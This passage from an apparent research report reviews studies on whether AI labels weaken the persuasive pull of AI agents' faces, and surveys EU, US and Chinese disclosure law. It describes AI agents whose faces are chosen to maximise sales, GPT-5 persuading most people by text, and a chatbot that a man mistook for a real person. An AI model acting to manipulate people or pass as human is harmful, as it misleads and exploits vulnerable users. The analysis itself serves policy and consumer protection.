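Here *p* is the share of people who normally say yes, *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If 40% normally say yes and a difference of 5 percentage points matters, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05², or about 1,500 people per face, so comparing the two faces would take about 3,000 people.

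To test whether a face matters more when the arguments are weak, researchers have to estimate its effect separately for weak and strong arguments, each with half of the participants, and compare the two. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 12,000 people, even without the voice-only groups. That is many more than in any of the experiments above, and it would be expensive for a university that has to pay each participant. A company whose agent served shoppers at the same rate as the Japanese retailer's voice agent would have 12,000 conversations in about six days, with customers spending their own money, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

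## Whether telling people it is an AI reduces its influence

In the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, nearly everyone who had talked to GPT-5 knew that it was an AI, and it still persuaded most of them. Knowing that an agent is an AI does not necessarily make people resist it. But nobody in that experiment saw a label identifying the adviser as an AI, and the adviser had no face.

Labelling an agent as an AI could have three effects. It could correct a false belief, so that a caller who thought the supplement company's agent was a woman in a call centre learns that it is an AI. It could make the agent seem less trustworthy or less expert. It could also reduce compliance, so that fewer callers buy. Correcting the false belief has some value in itself because it ends the deception about who is on the line, but it does not help a caller who still buys the pills for the same bad reasons.

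### Whether people believe the label

People mostly believe labels about who wrote a text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 92% of those who saw a label believed it. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so the AI label gave most readers new information.

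Labels can also work on videos of a familiar face. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people labelled videos of President Biden, some real and some fake. Participants later correctly remembered 93.8% of the fake videos as fake.

The results are weaker for strangers. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made deepfakes of two invented people: a local official who admits taking a bribe, and a vegan influencer who admits eating meat. Some participants read a warning just before the video that it was a deepfake. Across three experiments, 60% to 82% of those who read the warning and then watched the deepfake believed it was fake. Most of the participants who believed this gave visual flaws or something else in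 the video as a reason, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. If a face has no visible flaws, these viewers would have only the label to rely on, and some might not believe it.

### An openly artificial doctor

*Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance* tested whether a medical avatar loses influence when it is open about being artificial. Sartore and Signori, at the University of Verona, recruited 338 women aged 40 to 80 online. Each woman saw a recommendation either to have a mammogram or to begin psychotherapy. The advice came either from a human professional (the physician Dr Elena Ferrini or the psychotherapist Dr Mariasole Conti) or from a highly realistic avatar of the same professional, named Medai or Luna and clearly identified as an AI assistant. The advice on each topic was identical whoever gave it.

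The women trusted the avatars less than the humans (an average of 5.08 versus 5.73 out of 7) and thought the avatars' information slightly less accurate (5.25 versus 5.64). Sartore and Signori report that the avatars also seemed eerier, but their table gives the avatars 4.38 for eeriness and the humans 5.25. Those figures support the claim only if a higher score means less eerie, and Sartore and Signori do not explain whether it does.

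The women also said how likely they were to book an appointment, look for more information and recommend the service to others. These intentions averaged 4.82 for the avatars and 4.72 for the humans. Although the women trusted the avatars somewhat less, their intentions to comply were no weaker on average.

Sartore and Signori call the two sets of intentions "statistically equivalent", which goes further than their evidence. Failing to find a difference is not the same as showing that there isn't one. To show equivalence, researchers decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible, then check that the plausible range lies within that limit. Sartore and Signori report no such test and no calculation of how large an effect they could have detected, but their averages, standard deviations and group sizes are enough to estimate the range:

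standard error = √(1.64² / 174 + 1.78² / 164) ≈ 0.19

95% confidence interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.19, or about −0.27 to +0.47

The openly artificial avatar could therefore have lowered intentions by up to about a quarter of a point or raised them by nearly half a point. A larger drop is unlikely. The drop for the labelled avatar in the Chinese study of cancer screening by Wang and colleagues was 0.36 points, which is outside this range. But if the true drop were 0.2 points, the Verona study would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it.

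The average may also hide opposite effects. The avatar's effect on intentions differed between mammography and psychotherapy (*p* = .030), by roughly 0.7 points when calculated from the reported test. The avatar might have raised intentions by about 0.4 points for one kind of care and lowered them by 0.3 for the other. Sartore and Signori don't give the four separate averages, so it isn't clear for which kind of care the effect was more positive.

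They suggest that a serious health risk makes people pay more attention to the message and less to who is giving it, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the advice mattered to each woman, and they had no low-stakes message for comparison. They also suggest that Wang and colleagues found a penalty because their study did not fully disclose that the avatar was artificial. This is doubtful, since the avatar videos carried a notice that AI had generated them.

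The bigger limitation is that every avatar in the Verona experiment had a label, so the experiment can't show what effect the label had. It only compares an openly artificial adviser with an unlabelled human one.

### The same avatar with and without a label

Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, included that comparison, with talking avatars. In December 2023 they asked 650 American adults to imagine having dental implant surgery, then showed each a video of aftercare instructions given by a real woman, a realistic avatar or an animated avatar. Half of the avatar groups were told beforehand that AI had generated the video.

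Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to follow the instructions and to return to the same dentist. The averages for the real woman were 6.52 and 6.48, respectively. The table gives the differences from those averages.

| Video | Follow the instructions | Return to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic avatar, no label | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Realistic avatar, labelled | −0.16 | −0.31 |
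| Animated avatar, no label | −0.26 | −0.51 |
| Animated avatar, labelled | −0.10 | −0.32 |

Benadof and colleagues conclude that disclosure made people less willing to return to the dentist. But they compared the labelled avatars with the real woman, so that drop includes the effect of using an avatar at all. Comparing the labelled and unlabelled versions of the same avatar isolates the effect of the label. When the realistic avatar was labelled, intention to follow the instructions was about 0.17 points lower and willingness to return was 0.16 lower. When the animated avatar was labelled, they were 0.16 and 0.19 higher. With about 130 people in each group, all four differences could be due to chance.

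The study found that people's answers about following instructions were equivalent for the unlabelled realistic avatar and the real woman, within a margin set in advance. It did not show this for the labelled version. Answers were also so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for anything to raise them, and few people would say they plan to ignore a dentist's instructions after surgery. A label might matter more when the speaker is selling something that people can easily refuse.

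### Portraits and political messages

If an AI label worked by making the face less convincing, it should lower ratings of how trustworthy the person looks. Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this with still portraits in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*. They used an app to generate new portraits of 12 people from stock photographs. Each of 817 American adults rated three pictures, either all photographs or all generated. The captions named a photography agency or said that an AI tool had made the image from real photos of the person. About half of the participants saw false captions, which let the researchers separate the effect of the caption from that of the picture.

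The AI caption lowered ratings of the picture's quality by 0.15 points out of 7. It lowered ratings of the person's trustworthiness by only 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 9, with a plausible range from a drop of 0.27 to a rise of 0.17. The study had a good chance of detecting a drop of about 0.3 points, so a label probably doesn't worsen this kind of first impression much. People who said they knew little about AI thought worse of the person when they saw the AI caption, while those who said they knew a lot tended to think better of the person.

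Long and colleagues' caption told viewers that there was a real person behind the picture. A label on an invented agent would have to state that there is no such person, which is a stronger reason to disregard the face. *Are natural faces merely labelled as artificial trusted less?* tested something closer to this by describing some photographs of real people as artificial. When the researchers pooled the results of its five experiments, which had 867 participants in total, the faces described as artificial seemed less trustworthy. A label may also have more effect when people can compare labelled and unlabelled faces, but each of Long and colleagues' participants saw only one kind of caption. Navajas Fernández and colleagues found a similar pattern with avatars, which lost more trust when viewers also saw real speakers.

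The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues showed no face, but it measured persuasion more directly. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message, which raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, with an estimated rise of 0.11 points and a plausible range from a drop of 1.73 to a rise of 1.96. Even at the low end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. This null result is therefore much more informative than the one from Verona.

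The label described the author as an *expert* AI model, though, and the messages were factual arguments on subjects few people have strong views about. Older participants did respond less well to messages labeled as AI than to those labeled as human, by about 3 points. This is mildly encouraging, since the Xiaohai videos targeted older women.

Other studies of labelled text have found larger effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. In another study, people considered the source less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. Labels on images can also affect belief more than behaviour. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on social media posts reduced belief in the pictures'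 implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11.

Telling customers that they were dealing with a machine could reduce purchases even though the conversation stayed the same, according to research on customer service chatbots by Luo and colleagues (2019), which Long and colleagues cite. This may be the most worrying result for the supplement company. Customers may hang up when they hear the word "AI", which paid survey participants have little reason to do, so the survey results are poor evidence that a label would have no effect on a real call.

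### Warnings that a video is fake

A deepfake warning should reduce a video's influence more than an ordinary AI label does. Viewers learn from the warning that the event on screen never happened, so they have good reason to ignore the video completely. Customers who learn from a label that a sales agent is an AI still don't know whether the supplement it is selling works.

Even these warnings remove only part of the deepfake's influence. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky asked participants whether the official was guilty, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Participants who watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession averaged −0.29. Those who saw the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14, and those who received a specific warning averaged 0.62.

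effect of the video without a warning: 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43

effect with the warning: 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91

The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. People who did not believe the warning accounted for some, but not all, of the remaining effect. Participants who had seen some kind of warning and agreed the video was fake still averaged 0.43.

The official was invented for the experiment, which makes the result hard to interpret. Participants may have accepted the confession as true only within the story. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

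Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. An AI-generated witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run, and a warning reduced belief in the accusation but did not eliminate it. In one experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness to some viewers as a respected doctor and to others as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect the video had when viewers heard that the witness was a respected doctor and got no warning.

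Feelings about a person may be harder to correct than beliefs. PsyPost reports on research where fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not undo the damage to the politicians' reputations. That damage had largely faded within a week, which is too late to help someone who has to make a decision during a call.

### Why a first impression might outlast the label

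One possible reason is that people form an impression of a face within a fraction of a second, before they can read a notice and think about what it means. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because people who were warned before watching the deepfake videos were still influenced by them.

Another possibility is that the label only identifies the picture's origin, while viewers use the face to judge what the speaker is like. Long and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. They suggest that people care how a picture was made when they judge the picture, but go by the face when they judge the person, and the caption doesn't change the face. On a video call, the face also stays on screen, so it can renew the impression long after the caller has read the label.

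An experiment by Mileva and colleagues gives this idea some support, since listeners could not ignore a human face when judging a voice.

Callers may also keep relying on the face because they have no better way to judge the seller. Spearing and colleagues describe a theory that a correction can leave a gap in someone's understanding of an event, and that people fill it with the discredited information if they have no alternative. A label identifies the saleswoman as an AI but doesn't give callers another way to judge the seller, such as a record of complaints or refunds.

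All of these explanations are hypotheses for AI agents. None of the experiments in this section varied both the label and how trustworthy the agent's face looked, so they can't show whether a label weakens the effect of the face. Suppose that, without a label, 7% of callers buy from a trustworthy-looking agent and 5% from a shifty-looking one. If a label lowers these figures to 6% and 4%, the trustworthy face still adds two percentage points to sales. If both figures become 5%, callers have stopped relying on the face. Comparing only labelled and unlabelled agents wouldn't distinguish these two outcomes.

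### What labels do to everything without one

People who get used to labels may assume that anything without one is genuine. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 imitation Instagram posts, six with real news photographs and six with images generated or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

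The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by about as much. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations among people who had seen labels on others. At those rates, the added belief in about five unlabelled images would equal the lost belief in one labelled image.

Much of that extra belief may be justified, because most of the unlabelled images were real. Belief clearly rose for real photographs, but the increase for unlabelled AI images was about half as large and could have been zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that the study was too small to settle whether the two increases differ. More belief in real photographs is welcome, so the harm depends on how much the effect also raises belief in unlabelled fakes, which rewards whoever left off the label.

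The study used news-style images, so applying its findings to agents is a guess. If most companies label their avatars, callers may come to assume that an unlabelled face on a video call is human. The supplement company would then gain more from breaking the rule than if nobody used labels.

Labels and warnings can also make people suspicious of things that are real. According to Royal Holloway, people in one study trusted information in general much less once they realised that some of the faces were artificial. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, a general reminder that deepfakes exist made participants less sure of the official's guilt even when the video was real, and did not make them more likely to identify a fake video as fake. The researchers advise against such reminders. But *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that AI labels on headlines did not reduce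 trust in the news as a whole.

### At the start, again later, or all the time

The deepfake experiments gave people a single warning in the most favourable conditions. Spearing and colleagues showed it alone on the screen for at least five seconds. They point out that real labels are often subtle and easy to miss, and so may work less well.

In *From AI labels to trust*, Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) showed 617 people aged 18 to 25 an AI-generated video about a method for managing study time. The video lasted nearly five and a half minutes, and half of the participants watched it with a notice in the top corner throughout, labelling the content as synthetic. The notice made the video seem less authentic but did not clearly change trust in its information or willingness to use the method. The size of the drop in authenticity is uncertain, because the paper's averages imply 0.71 points out of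 7 and its statistical model implies much less. The paper also doesn't describe a presenter, so the study may not be evidence about faces.

The amount of detail in a disclosure may matter as well as its timing. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, showed social media posts to 60 high school students in China. A simple label beside the name of an AI account increased trust in its replies, while adding a technical explanation slightly reduced it. Each group had only about 20 students, so this is weak evidence. If simple labels do raise trust, they would help the supplement company.

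None of these studies compared a single notice with a permanent one or tested repeated reminders during a conversation. A caller could forget a notice given at the start of a long call, or stop noticing one that stays on the screen. A spoken reminder just before payment would avoid both problems, but nobody has shown that it would change what the caller buys.

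## What the law requires

In the European Union, the United States and China, most of the law on AI agents with avatars is about disclosure, and little of it concerns how an agent looks. Suppose the supplement company now behaves well, except that it chose its agent's face from forty options because sales were highest with it. The face is realistic but belongs to nobody, and the agent wears ordinary clothes. It opens each call by saying that it is an AI working for the company, and everything it says about the pills is true.

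### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities must judge each case on its facts.

The EU AI Act bans manipulation only if an AI system uses a certain kind of technique, the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each condition but are not binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts the causal link between technique, distortion and harm as a further condition.

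The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The adviser's face is in plain view, unlike the usual example of a subliminal technique, an image that flashes by too quickly for anyone to notice. "Purposefully manipulative" fits better. The European Commission uses it for techniques meant to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. Choosing a face because it triggers an unfounded snap judgement arguably qualifies. The ban might still apply if the company let software choose the face, because it also covers AI systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

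The adviser is least likely to count as deceptive, because it has disclosed what it is. But the Commission accepts that chatbots and deepfakes may sometimes distort people's behaviour despite a notice, and the ban could then still apply.

A technique causes material distortion when it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The Commission expects a substantial effect, and borrows consumer law's test of how an average, reasonably observant person would react. If the chosen face raises the purchase rate from 5% to 5.5%, about five more people buy out of every 1,000 callers. It would be hard to argue from this that the average caller could no longer make an informed decision. But a regulator needs to show only that the technique was likely to change behaviour, and the company's own test results would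 be good evidence of that.

Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effect on each person must also be material. One unnecessary €40 bottle of pills probably isn't enough, but the harm could be significant if callers gave up a prescribed treatment or spent their savings. *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) criticises the notion of significant harm as ambiguous.

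A related ban covers AI systems that exploit people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is a system that targets older people with expensive medical treatments. Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, but the general ban on manipulation may cover systems that exploit it. If Xiaohai, the invented student, could hold live conversations and talked older women out of large sums, either ban might apply, though the case would be much weaker if the women were only sold overpriced cooking oil.

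*Recital 29* of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, excludes common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, from harmful manipulation as long as they comply with the law. The European Commission gives the example of an AI companion with human-like features that make it more appealing. The ban does not apply if the companion uses no other manipulative practices and is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The disclosed adviser would probably fall outside the ban for similar reasons.

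The company would take a bigger risk by adapting the face to each caller. The Commission considers a system manipulative if it secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Secretly blending the caller's features into the adviser's face, as Bailenson and colleagues did with politicians' faces, seems closer to that example than showing everyone the same face. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

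### Europe's disclosure rules

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets out the disclosure duties. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must design an interactive AI so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first interaction. If the supplement company rents its agent from a vendor, the vendor has this duty. If the company assembles an agent from open tools like AVTR-1 and runs it under its own name, the company is the provider.

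The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list avatars among the systems covered. Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A human-looking picture or a natural voice makes the AI less obvious, so a realistic face strengthens the duty to disclose. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word like "assistant" is not enough.

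Agents must also disclose whom they act for, which helps callers who might otherwise mistake a friendly adviser for an independent one. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where people are more likely to be misled, including in health and financial advice. An adviser on joint pain would probably need to give them. An agent must identify itself as an AI whenever someone asks.

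Companies that use AI professionally have a separate duty to label deepfakes. The AI Act defines these as generated or manipulated content that resembles "existing persons", objects or events and falsely appears authentic. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist, and explicitly mention realistic AI avatars. This seems to stretch the word a long way, since an invented face belongs to nobody. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject the interpretation. Until it does, companies have good reason to label invented faces as well as copies of real ones. An obvious cartoon would probably not need a deepfake label, but callers would still have to be told that they were talking to an AI.

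Providers must also add machine-readable marks to generated images, sound and text so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Callers can't see these marks, so the marks don't reduce a face's influence during a call. A provider may leave them out of live video that nobody records if marking isn't technically feasible and viewers know that AI generated the video.

A voluntary code, which the Commission announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), gives companies one way to show that they comply with the rules on marks and deepfakes. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that deployers who follow the code use the EU's AI icon or an equivalent label, and a spoken disclaimer where a visible one isn't possible.

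Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed some of the dates and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Generators on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that this delay did not extend to the other disclosure duties. All of Article 50 therefore applies now.

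The Omnibus also postponed the obligations for many "high-risk" systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The delay affects some video agents, because the high-risk category includes software that infers emotions from faces or voices. If the adviser infers callers' emotions this way, the company must already tell them, but many of the stricter safeguards will come later.

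A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. But the article does not restrict which face a company may choose, as long as people know that it is artificial. The European Commission warns that a system that complies with Article 50 may still be unlawful under other rules.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, one of those other rules, may come closer to restricting the choice of face. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. As the European Commission notes, consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so the sale of a single bottle could be enough. The Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. A consumer authority would still have to explain why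 this face is unfair when a personable human sales representative is not.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that makes AI agents identify themselves, so the duty depends mostly on the state. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable, so the adviser's opening sentence would satisfy this law.

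California's companion-chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must say that the companion is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law exempts bots that only provide customer service, which probably includes the supplement adviser, but it would cover an AI friend that occasionally recommended supplements.

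Another Californian law from January 2026 comes closer to regulating appearance. It prohibits AI systems and their advertising from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply a licensed health professional is providing the advice, so an agent can't call itself "Dr" or "your nurse". It is less clear whether an agent that wore a white coat but never used such a title would break the law, because the text refers to words. This could be an important gap, since people seem to prefer health advice from avatars in white coats.

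New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human, though they need not do so more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of self-harm. Like California's law, New York's exempts systems that businesses use solely for customer service.

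A newer New York law, in force since June 2026, requires anyone who produces an advertisement that they know contains a "synthetic performer" to disclose this conspicuously. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A recorded video of the adviser would clearly need the notice. It is less certain that a live sales conversation counts as an advertisement, but the adviser has disclosed that it is an AI anyway.

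At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The adviser's label and truthful claims make deception hard to prove. The case would be different if the adviser said that the pills had cured its own knees, because an FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans testimonials from people who do not exist.

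A practice can be unfair without creating a false impression. The FTC must show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, so this test suits the problem better than the EU's ban on manipulation. But callers can hang up, look up the pills or buy something else, so the company would argue that they could easily avoid the loss. The FTC would have to persuade a court that people can't reasonably avoid an influence they don't notice.

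### China

China already has binding rules on synthetic media. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, require conspicuous labels on generated faces and simulated conversation that could confuse the public. Further rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The cancer-screening avatar in Wang and colleagues' experiment carried the kind of notice these rules require.

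China's rules on human-like interaction are also final. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that five government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the rules cover services that simulate a person's personality and communication style while offering emotional care, companionship or support. Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit addictive use. They may not use sensitive personal data from these conversations to train AI models.

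Work assistants are exempt, and an adviser that only discusses joint pain would probably not count as a companion. An interactive Xiaohai might count, because he would offer affection as well as sell cooking oil. Even if he did, none of the duties IAPP describes would stop a company from giving him an innocent face.

Separate rules on "digital humans" deal more directly with avatars, but were still in draft when the consultation closed on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. Li (2026) reports in *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* that the rules cover virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour. In a guide for retailers, the lawyer Huang Chunlin applies the rules to avatars used in marketing, customer service and live-streamed sales, which would include the supplement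 adviser.

GDN Online reports that the draft would require a prominent "digital human" label on all such content. It would also stop companies from using someone's personal information to create a digital human without consent, and from offering virtual intimate relationships to people under 18. The consent rule could prevent a company from secretly blending a caller's face into the adviser's, but it would not stop the company from choosing an invented face that sells well.

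Chinese rules on ethical review could affect how a company makes that choice. Latham & Watkins describe measures from March 2026 that require organisations to set up ethics committees if their AI work may pose ethical risks. The measures also require expert review of some high-risk work that affects behaviour, emotions or health. Testing forty faces on people in pain could count as high-risk, but it isn't clear that the authorities would class a sales test that way.

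### The disclosed adviser under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to the supplement company's adviser, with its invented face, ordinary clothes, truthful claims and opening notice.

| Rules | Has the company met the disclosure duty? | Do they restrict the choice of face? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, if the notice is clear and the adviser repeats it when needed | No |
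| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No separate duty | Only if the face materially distorts decisions and significant harm is likely |
| EU consumer law | Probably, if callers also get the required product information | Possibly, if an authority can show that the choice is unfair |
| California | Yes | No, though the adviser may not claim a health licence |
| New York | Yes, if any recorded advertisements carry the notice too | No |
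| US federal law | No general duty to identify an AI | Only if the face deceives people or causes substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid |
| China, rules in force | Yes, if the label is conspicuous | No specific limit on trustworthy looks, though ethical review might apply |
| China, draft on digital humans | Yes, if the "digital human" label is prominent | Only if the face uses someone's personal information without consent |

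The company can meet every disclosure duty with a clear label, a few reminders and the name of the business. None of these duties specifically prevents it from keeping the face that led to the most sales. General rules on manipulation and unfair practices might, but a regulator would have to prove much more than that the company chose the face to increase sales.

### Whether the law should cover the choice of face

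The best argument for extending the law is that callers learn from disclosure that the face is artificial, but not that the company tested forty faces and kept the one people found hardest to refuse. The company knows how much that face adds to its sales, but a caller can't work that out from a single conversation. Each caller also loses too little to make a complaint worthwhile, even if their combined losses are large.

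The EU bans subliminal techniques in broadcast advertising without requiring proof of harm in each case. Someone who thinks a face chosen through sales tests also bypasses judgement could argue for a similar ban. The comparison is imperfect, though, because callers can see the face, unlike a subliminal image, and may be able to discount its influence.

The main argument against a new ban is that nobody has measured how much a trustworthy face adds to the sales of a talking AI agent that discloses it is an AI. The largest effects come from silent faces in trust games, and they mostly disappeared when participants could also see a partner's record. This objection matters especially in the United States, where the constitution protects advertising. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* test of 1980, a government restricting lawful, truthful advertising must show that the rule directly advances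 a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. A state would struggle to show this with current evidence. Courts are generally more lenient towards rules that make companies disclose plain facts, which helps explain why disclosure is the usual remedy.

A ban would also be hard to write. Every face looks trustworthy to some degree, so lawmakers would have to limit how trustworthy a face may look. If they set the limit at the average rating for photographs of real people, they would ban many ordinary generated faces, including ones that nobody had chosen for looking trustworthy. If raters were prejudiced against an ethnic group, the limit would also treat that group's faces differently for no good reason. And a clinic might have to replace a friendly face that kept nervous patients from hanging up.

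A narrower law could regulate how companies choose the face. It might forbid them to select faces by sales results in areas such as health and finance, where a bad decision can do serious harm. Lawmakers would not have to define a trustworthy face, and the company in the example would clearly break the law. But another company could get a similar result by asking a designer for someone who looks honest, or by renting a face that a vendor had already tested on other firms' customers.

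Lawmakers could instead require companies to keep the results of their face tests and give them to regulators on request. This would not restrict any face and would cost little, since a company that runs such a test already has the figures. It would also give regulators the evidence about real purchases that academic experiments lack. The case for a ban would be much stronger if the records showed that certain faces mainly helped to sell poor products, but a ban would be unnecessary if changing the face hardly affected sales.

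## Design rules for the face of an agent

A company can obey the disclosure laws and still give its agent whichever face sells best. Vendors, professional bodies and regulators could also set rules for the face itself. Researchers have tested labels on avatars, but most of the other rules below rest on inferences from studies of human faces and of AI without a face.

### Removing the face or making it obviously artificial

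The bluntest rule would ban faces on agents that deal with money, health or votes, so that a face couldn't influence callers. An honest seller might lose little under this rule, since players in Rezlescu and colleagues' trust game invested roughly the usual amount when they didn't see a partner's face.

The rule would not change the agent's words, and GPT-5 persuaded most people by text alone. People can also treat a program as a person when it has no face. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the text chatbot Eliza in the 1960s, was disturbed by how quickly people formed a relationship with it, according to the American campaign group Public Citizen. *Tavus call bot sparks AI scam, psychosis fears* (Lyon, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a 76-year-old man believed that a Facebook chatbot called "Big sis Billie" was a real person, accepted its invitation to visit, and fell on the way. He died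 of his injuries days later.

A company could also evade the rule by calling its joint-pain pills a "wellness" product, by using a friendly avatar to sell them and then sending the customer to a page without a face to pay, or by testing forty voices instead of forty faces.

A milder rule would allow a face but require it to look plainly artificial, like a cartoon. This mainly prevents callers from thinking they are talking to a human. In Nautilus, Anil Seth accepts that some humanlike behaviour in AI may be hard to avoid and can even help, but he wants people to be able to tell AI from humans. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 2023 warning that "counterfeit people" would exploit our fears and anxieties. Some in the industry agree, at least in principle. According to Axios, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has argued that companies should build AI for people and not "to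 be a digital person".

A cartoon can still look trustworthy, as some of the plainly computer-drawn faces in Rezlescu and colleagues' trust game did. *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025) tested eight versions of a robot's face at the University of Sheffield, with different eye sizes, eye shapes and eyebrow widths. Participants rated each version and decided how much to invest with it. Larger eyes did not increase trust, contrary to what the researchers had expected, possibly because the large round ones looked unnatural. A designer may therefore have to test a cartoon to make it look trustworthy, which the supplement company is willing to do.

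The way a face moves can also affect trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the uncanny valley and trust, includes an experiment in which people trusted an agent more, and found it less eerie, when its slight facial expressions matched its words. For *The Myths and Mess of Conversational Video AI* (2026), Robertson spent a week at StoryFile, which turns recorded interviews into videos people can question. Staff wanted customers to feel they had met the person, so they had interviewees look straight into the camera and record nods to play while the viewer speaks. A cartoon can also nod and hold eye contact, so a rule about drawing style would not restrict these techniques.

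One practical advantage of the stylised-face rule is that a regulator could check compliance. The regulator might show a few seconds of the agent to 100 people and require at least 95 to say that it isn't human. There is no comparably simple test for whether a face looks *too* honest. The rule's main drawback is that a cartoon may seem out of place in a clinic or bank.

### Taking the choice away from the company

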